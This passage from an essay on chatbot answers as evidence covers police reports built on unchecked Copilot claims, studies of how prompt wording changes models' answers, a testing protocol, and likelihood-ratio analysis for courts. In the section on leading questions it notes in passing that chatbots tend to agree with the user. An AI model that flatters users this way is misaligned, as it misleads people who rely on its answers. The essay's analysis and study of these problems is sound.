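The simplest protection is to write the source beside every factual claim before it goes into a plan or report. A note reading "Copilot, 5 September, not checked" beside the West Ham match would have warned later readers. Instead, the claim passed without one through an email, a tactical plan and a briefing. An officer trying to verify it in October could have found three police records that agreed, all based on the same search.

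If the source had been marked as a chatbot, someone would have had to look for a better one. Anyone who checked either club's published results would have found the error in a few minutes. If the match wasn't listed there, the correct entry was that the national system held no record of trouble at Maccabi's matches in Britain.

The Amsterdam claims needed a different check, because they were about events that the Dutch police had seen. West Midlands Police could have emailed the relevant page to the Dutch police and asked them to correct it. This could have caught mistakes whether they came from Copilot, a misunderstanding or a guess. Guildford conceded to MPs that the force had not gone back to the Dutch police even about the figure of 5,000 officers.

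Tracing sentences to their sources would not have been enough in the Victorian case. It can catch a false statement, but a report can also mislead by leaving out a danger or describing it too mildly. A supervisor would also have had to list the risks recorded in the case notes and confirm that the draft described each one as seriously as the notes did. To protect the child's information, the department had to act before the worker opened ChatGPT.

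The Chicago agents could have written down what they remembered before using any software, then compared the finished report with their own video. They should have removed anything that was in neither the agent's memory nor the footage. An agent who still wanted help with the wording could have kept the original account so that a court could see what ChatGPT had added.

Managers also need to ask the right person whether anyone used a chatbot. After the hearing on 1 December, Guildford had five weeks to ask the intelligence manager directly, and to ask to see the search itself, before he told MPs that his force did not use AI.

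## Measuring prompt dependence and deciding how much it should count

A court may know that a chatbot's answer came from a leading prompt without knowing how much the prompt affected the answer. Researchers have measured the effects of wording and repetition on many models, but their figures differ so widely that someone who wants to rely on a particular answer usually has to test it.

### Asking the same legal question 20 times

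Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, measured how much models' answers to hard questions varied from run to run. They used a language model to summarise 500 federal appeals in which the judges had split two to one, each in five paragraphs with the names changed. They then asked three other models which party should win, giving each model the same prompt 20 times per case at a temperature of zero.

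Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured different parties in different runs on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4%. A legal expert compared pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed only in how much weight they gave the arguments. A lawyer who saw only one answer could not have told from its reasoning that the next run would favour the other side.

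The questions were hard by design, since appeal judges had disagreed about every one. Easier questions would probably produce less variation, but people seldom go to court over them.

### Nine ways to ask about an insurance claim

Purushothama and colleagues, whose criticism of judges' chatbot experiments is discussed above, held the facts constant and changed the question. They wrote nine versions of a question about each of 138 insurance claims, such as whether a damaged GPS unit counted as a car "accessory". Some versions reversed the order of "yes or no", some asked whether the customer was *not* covered, and some asked the model to agree or disagree with a statement. The researchers based each verdict on the model's probabilities instead of a randomly drawn answer, so chance had little effect.

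The study tested 15 models, for a total of 2,070 combinations of model and claim. All nine versions of the question led to the same verdict in only nine of these combinations.

That result sounds worse than it is, because a combination counted as inconsistent if even one of its nine verdicts differed. One version asked whether the model disagreed that the customer was not covered, a double negative that confuses people too. GPT-4 reached the same verdict under at least seven of the nine versions for 125 of the 138 claims. But even without the four most troublesome versions, the verdicts were unanimous only a third of the time.

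The law professor Jonathan Choi tested fewer disputes with many more wordings. According to Purushothama and colleagues, Choi had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract disputes and found that several models were considerably sensitive to wording. Some of the paraphrases changed the text substantially, so part of the effect may come from asking a slightly different question. Choi also measured the relative probability of the two possible answers, and one answer's probability can rise from 60% to 90% without changing which answer is more likely.

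### Comparing rewording with repetition

In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) measured both kinds of variation in one experiment. They gave 25 models 880 items to assess, including statements to mark as true or false and summaries to rate for coherence from one to five. Each model assessed each item twice under one instruction and twice under a reworded one. The researchers then subtracted each model's agreement with itself on identical prompts from its agreement across the two wordings.

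Rewording reduced agreement by an average of 5.7 percentage points for true-or-false statements and 18.1 points for coherence ratings. A chatbot's estimate of someone's share of the blame may therefore depend more on wording than its answer to a yes-or-no question does.

One small model, Llama 3 8B, gave each summary the same rating every time the researchers repeated the exact prompt, but a third of the ratings changed when they reworded it. A test that only repeated the prompt would have missed this inconsistency.

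Taking the majority answer from many runs does not solve the problem either. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) describes a small test in which two models compared pairs of responses under two equivalent instructions, 20 times each. Changing the instruction reversed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

### Results that no longer describe current models

Newer models have replaced all three in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's main experiment, so the 10.6% and 50.4% figures can't be taken as facts about chatbots in use in late 2026. The same goes for the nine unanimous results in 2,070. Purushothama and colleagues chose models that, apart from GPT-4, had little tuning after their initial training, to test whether reading a vast amount of text is enough. They report that a 2026 follow-up by Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider found GPT-5 relatively robust to rewording when it reasoned before answering,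 although its answers still did not closely match people's.

The most recent evidence comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), which tested 18 models in November, most of them released since July. The 544 questions were easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture had no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and each model answered every variant six times.

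The five best models gave the right answer 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers also calculated how often a model would get all four variants right in four runs each, which takes 16 correct answers. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure. Much of the drop comes from requiring all 16 answers to be correct, since a model that was right 99% of the time, with errors scattered at random, would meet that requirement only 85% of the time.

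These percentages do not apply to ordinary questions, because the researchers kept only prompts that at least one earlier model had failed. The variants were also not pure paraphrases, and some had different correct answers. Errors in reading pictures accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. On text-only groups, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on the 16-answer measure.

Some newer models still react to wording. In Bellibatlu and colleagues' experiment, agreement between Claude Opus 4.7's coherence ratings fell from 91.6% on identical prompts to 73.6% on reworded ones. Agreement between Gemini 3.7 Flash's true-or-false verdicts fell only from 99.2% to 97.6%. *Beyond Expert Benchmarks* reports a test of three frontier models on legal tasks that described the same facts in an expert's words, in plain words and in the words of someone distressed. The effect of the wording ranged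 from almost nothing to significant, depending on the model.

The experiments used only rewordings that were meant to be fair, so they provide little guidance on a prompt like the 3M expert's, which specified the conclusion. Even if the general figure for prompt dependence is low, the prompt used in the case still needs to be tested.

### A protocol for testing one answer

Suppose the landlord in the heater example wants to rely on a chatbot's answer that the heater is safe to leave on overnight. A fair test would go as follows.

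1. **Fix the plan first.** Write down the phrasings, the number of runs and what counts as calling the heater safe. Otherwise the tester can stop as soon as the results look good.
2. **Ask a neutral question that names both answers**, such as "Is this heater safe or unsafe to leave on overnight?", and reverse the order in half the runs. An early version of *JudgeSense*, which the researchers withdrew, always put the better text first in its comparisons, so a model that always picked the first text looked perfect.
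3. **Ask the opposed question**, "Is it dangerous to leave this heater on overnight?" If the chatbot answers yes to this and also yes when asked whether the heater is safe, its yes means little.
4. **Add leading prompts in both directions**, and the exact prompt from the case with everything that came before it.
5. **Have someone else check the neutral and opposed versions.** In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, two other models had to accept each rewording as equivalent, which left 262 of the original 285.
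6. **Run each phrasing at least 20 times**, in a new conversation each time. If a chatbot gives the less common answer 10% of the time, five runs will miss it 59% of the time and 20 runs only 12%.
7. **Use several models from different companies**, including the version in the case if it is still available, and record the settings. Kelly and colleagues found that Gemini 4 Carbon's score for consistent answers to mathematical and symbolic tasks fell from 97.5% to 55.1% when they reduced its reasoning effort.
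8. **Ask about heaters whose safety is already known**, some safe and some unsafe.
9. **Report every answer**, including refusals and the results that hurt the party's case.

The fourth step needs leading prompts in both directions because a single one cannot show whether the chatbot followed the suggestion or would have given the same answer anyway.

### Separating the effect of wording from chance

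The following numbers are invented. Two chatbots answer each of four versions of the heater question 20 times, and the table shows how many answers call the heater safe.

| Phrasing | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral: "safe or unsafe?" | 10 | 10 |
| Opposed: "is it dangerous?" | 11 | 8 |
| Leading towards safe | 10 | 19 |
| Leading towards unsafe | 9 | 3 |
| All 80 answers | 40 | 40 |

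Both chatbots call the heater safe half the time overall, but their answers vary for different reasons. Statisticians measure the variation in a set of yes-or-no answers as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of "safe" answers. For each chatbot's 80 answers, that is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Calculating *p*(1 − *p*) separately for each of the four phrasings and averaging the results gives the variation between runs. The rest of the 0.25 is variation between phrasings.

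For Chatbot A, the average variance within phrasings is about 0.249, so wording accounts for only 0.5% of the variation. Chance could easily produce an effect that small, since the standard error of a 50% result over 20 runs is about 11 percentage points. For Chatbot B, the average is about 0.166. The remaining 0.084, a third of the total, is associated with wording, and a gap between 19 and 3 is far too large to attribute to chance.

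If the landlord's answer came from Chatbot A, the opponent should point out that another run could easily have given the opposite answer. If it came from Chatbot B, the opponent should first find out which prompt the landlord used. B's neutral and opposed results are close together, so nearly all of its wording effect comes from the leading prompts. The one-third figure would shrink if the tester left those prompts out, so a report should include the whole table and not just a summary percentage.

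### How far an answer should change someone's mind

To judge whether a "safe" answer is good evidence that the heater is safe, the tester needs more than the table: results for heaters known to be safe and for heaters known to be unsafe. The useful measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of getting a "safe" answer if the heater is safe, divided by the chance of getting that answer if it is unsafe.

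Suppose, again with invented figures, that a laboratory has found 100 heaters safe and 100 unsafe. With a leading prompt, the chatbot calls 90 of the safe heaters and 80 of the unsafe ones safe, a ratio of 90% ÷ 80%, or 1.125. With a neutral prompt, it calls 80 of the safe heaters and 20 of the unsafe ones safe, a ratio of 80% ÷ 20%, or 4.

The odds after the answer equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio. If a judge initially thinks the landlord's heater is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, the odds that it is safe are 1 to 1. A "safe" answer to the leading prompt makes those odds 1.125 to 1, a probability of about 53%. The same answer to the neutral prompt makes them 4 to 1, or 80%.

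The leading prompt got 90 correct answers on the safe heaters against 80 for the other prompt, so someone who tested only safe heaters would have preferred the worse prompt.

An answer that goes against the suggestion is stronger evidence than one that follows it. With the leading prompt, the chatbot calls 10% of the safe heaters unsafe and 20% of the unsafe ones. An "unsafe" answer therefore halves the odds that the heater is safe, which lowers the judge's estimate from 50% to 33%, while a "safe" answer raises it by only three points.

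The starting probability also matters. If a fire investigator's evidence had already reduced the probability that the heater was safe to 10%, the neutral answer would raise it to only about 31%.

If failed attempts are hidden, an answer to a neutral prompt can provide as little evidence as an answer to a leading one. Suppose the landlord enters the neutral prompt up to ten times and keeps the first "safe" answer. If each run is independent, he will almost certainly get one when the heater is safe, but he will also get one 89% of the time when it is unsafe, so the ratio falls from 4 to 1.12.

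These ratios are estimates based on 100 heaters of each kind. The 95% confidence interval for the neutral prompt runs from about 2.7 to 6. The interval for the leading prompt starts at about 1, so a "safe" answer to that prompt may be no evidence that a heater is safe.

### A test with real contracts

In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) tested models on a legal question with known answers. They took signed contracts, hid a term the parties had negotiated, and asked people and models to predict it from the rest of the document. Ordinary readers were right about half the time, practising lawyers 59% of the time and the models 88%.

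The models were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal, but right about 60% of the time when it was unusual. The average hides this difference, which would matter in court. Suppose one party says they agreed to the normal term and the other says they agreed to an unusual one. A model will nearly always predict the normal term if that is correct, but it may also predict it up to 40% of the time if the unusual term is correct. The likelihood ratio could then be as low as 2.5, which would move a judge who thought the normal term 50% likely to about 71%.

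Even that gain may be partly double counted. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how deals work. A judge who has considered what is normal in the trade has already taken some of those expectations into account.

### A stable answer can still be wrong

A chatbot that called every heater safe, on every run and under every phrasing, would give perfectly stable answers with a likelihood ratio of 1. Similarly, when asked the plain yes-or-no question in the insurance experiment, three of the 15 models gave the same verdict on all 138 claims, regardless of what the policy covered or what had gone wrong.

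Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most stable of the models that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compared. It named the same winner in all 20 runs on 89% of the questions, but its answers matched the court's decision only 53% of the time. If it was equally accurate for both sides, its answers had a likelihood ratio of about 1.12, almost the same as for the leading heater prompt. The court's decision is an imperfect standard because one of the three judges disagreed with it in each case.

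Suppose the chatbot in the neutral heater test always gives the same answer about a particular heater, and is wrong about 20 of every 100 heaters. Ten "safe" answers about the landlord's heater are then no stronger evidence than one. Multiplying together ten ratios of 4 would give odds of more than a million to one, but that would be correct only if each answer were an independent test of the heater.

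On average across the models that Kelly and colleagues tested, about half the shortfall on the 16-answer measure came from prompts that a model failed every time and half from prompts it failed only sometimes. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the most reliable model, nearly all the errors were repeated in every run, so asking again would have exposed very few of them. It got a typical prompt right at least once in four runs 97.9% of the time and in all four runs 97.5% of the time.

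Asking another model is a better check, but it is weaker than it looks because different models can make the same mistakes. Kelly and colleagues found that 15 of 18 models failed the same variant in one group of spatial reasoning questions. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found that pairs of models agreed on 70% to 79% of answers, although no model agreed with the courts more than 54% of the time. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite an estimate that nine leading models together provide about as much independent information as two.

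Models can also share a bias. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared models' and people's answers to 25 questions about whether conduct was reasonable. The models' answers broadly followed people's but varied less, and the models seemed to favour the government and corporations. Someone suing a government department might therefore get similar unfavourable answers from several chatbots.

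Some agreement will occur by chance. If a chatbot answers yes 90% of the time whatever the question, any two of its answers will match 82% of the time. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) examined 21 models that grade other models' work, across about 541,000 judgments, and criticized the usual way of checking such models for not accounting for chance agreement.

### Leading questions to witnesses

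Under Rule 611 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a lawyer should not normally ask a friendly witness leading questions, but may ask them when cross-examining the other side's witnesses. The concern, which also applies to chatbots, is that the answer may come from the questioner.

But a witness to the fire has a memory of it, which a leading question may distort but did not create. The chatbot did not see the fire, so if the prompt supplies the conclusion, the chatbot may have no independent knowledge that a better question could bring out.

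The reason for allowing leading questions in cross-examination does not apply to chatbots either. A hostile witness's agreement with the cross-examiner is persuasive because the witness had a reason to resist. A chatbot has no side in the lawsuit and tends to agree with the user, so the tenant gains little by getting it to agree with her after it agreed with the landlord.

The effect of a leading question is easier to remove with a chatbot than with a human witness. Once a lawyer's suggestion has changed a witness's memory, nobody can restore the original. With a chatbot, a tester can start a new conversation and ask a neutral question, provided the same model is still available and does not draw on the earlier chat. The judge can therefore ask for a new test instead of only telling the jury to be careful.

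### The wording of surveys

Surveys are a closer model for the test itself. Companies use them in trademark disputes to test whether consumers confuse two brands, and courts look at whether the questions suggested the answer. A careful surveyor gives different wordings to randomly chosen groups, rotates the order of the options and reports all the responses. The chatbot protocol uses the same precautions.

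Comparing repeated chatbot answers to a survey is misleading when each answer is treated as a separate respondent. Purushothama and colleagues recall Chief Justice John Roberts's suggestion that a poll of 100 ordinary English speakers would probably be the most useful way to settle what words mean. If 70 of them think "landscaping" includes a trampoline, that is evidence of how people use the word, whereas 70 yes answers in 100 runs of a chatbot show how likely that one model is to say yes. Judge Newsom's comparison with a survey in *Deleon* had this weakness.

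The usual margin of error is misleading for the same reason. If a chatbot answers yes in 70 of 100 runs, the margin is about nine percentage points. That is a fair guide to how the same chatbot would answer in another 100 runs, but it doesn't measure how far the chatbot's answers differ from the public's.

A survey is also direct evidence only of what the respondents think or understand. A poll of 1,000 people about whether the heater is safe would be worthless as proof of its safety, however well worded. Even a perfect analogy with surveys would therefore support chatbot evidence about the meaning of words, but not about heaters, wind speeds or magnetic bearings.

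### Excluding the answer or reducing its weight

Under Rule 401, evidence is relevant if it has "any tendency" to make a fact more or less probable. An answer with a likelihood ratio of 1.125 only just meets that standard, so a court that wants to exclude it needs another reason, such as the risk of misleading the jury.

That risk is real, because a juror sees the same confident paragraph about the heater whether the ratio is 1.125 or 4. To discount it properly, the juror would have to know how often the chatbot calls unsafe heaters safe, and nobody will know that unless someone has tested it. Jurors who are told to give the answer less weight because the prompt was leading still won't know whether to discount it by a tenth or almost completely.

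Arbel and Hoffman prefer to let courts weigh models' predictions as "ordinary, contestable evidence". Their argument is strongest for a contract dispute that a judge decides without a jury. Both sides have the contract, either can run it through a model cheaply, and the judge can ask for other phrasings of the prompt and give reasons for accepting or rejecting the results.

Low cost also makes the system easy to abuse. Purushothama and colleagues warn of "prompt shopping", in which a party keeps changing the question until it gets the answer it wants. If both sides do this, the court will receive two sets of answers, each favouring the side that submitted it, and learn almost nothing from them. The note to draft Rule 707 suggests that opponents could attack an answer with inconsistent outputs, which raises the same problem unless both sides disclose every attempt.

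The opposite policy is to exclude every answer until someone has validated the method. But for disputes about legal meaning, *Generative Misinterpretation* finds "no accessible source of ground truth". If that is right, nobody can validate the method for those disputes, and the rule becomes a permanent ban. That may be consistent with the paper's view that the models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers. Arbel and Hoffman's hidden contract terms offer a partial way to validate the method, because the correct term is known, but they are a less convincing test of what parties would have agreed about something they never considered.

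Validation is also expensive. The landlord would need dozens of heaters of known safety, and a laboratory that could certify them could also test his own. The expense is a fair objection to validation, but it is also a reason to prefer the laboratory's evidence.

Neither policy works for every chatbot statement, because prompt dependence matters differently depending on what the statement is meant to prove. The best rule is to require validation before a jury hears a chatbot's answer as proof of an outside fact. The party offering the answer should have to test the prompt it used on similar questions with known answers, and show that the chatbot is appreciably more likely to give such an answer when the fact is true. Jurors can then use the figures from these tests to decide how much any remaining variation should reduce the answer's weight.

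A judge sitting alone can be more flexible about admitting the answer, since the judge can read the test results and explain how much they reduce the answer's weight. Without any results, the answer should get almost no weight. The European Patent Office's board reached roughly that conclusion in the spinning-machine case, T 1193/23, though it was mainly concerned with whether ChatGPT's reading matched a specialist's.

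A fixed minimum ratio would be simple but arbitrary. A ratio of 2 might be useful if a fire destroyed the heater and little other evidence survives, but pointless if an engineer can still examine the heater. Small tests also give imprecise results. If the landlord had tested only 20 heaters of each kind and got the same percentages with the neutral prompt, the confidence interval for the ratio would run from about 1.6 to 10.

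When the tenant offers the sentence as the manufacturer's own statement, the chatbot's inaccuracy is no reason to exclude it, though the whole conversation should be in evidence. A limiting instruction should be enough to stop jurors from treating the sentence as proof that the heater was safe, since the tenant is arguing that it was unsafe.

The variation in a chatbot's answers is itself a finding, so it is a poor reason for a judge to exclude a regulator's sample. A tester's refusal to disclose the prompts and the number of attempts is a better reason, because without that information nobody can tell whether the product is dangerous or the tester kept asking until it gave a harmful answer.

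Calculations need a stricter approach than any of these, because a better tool is usually available. In *Weber*, a spreadsheet that both sides could check line by line would have been more useful than Copilot's totals, however thoroughly Copilot was tested.
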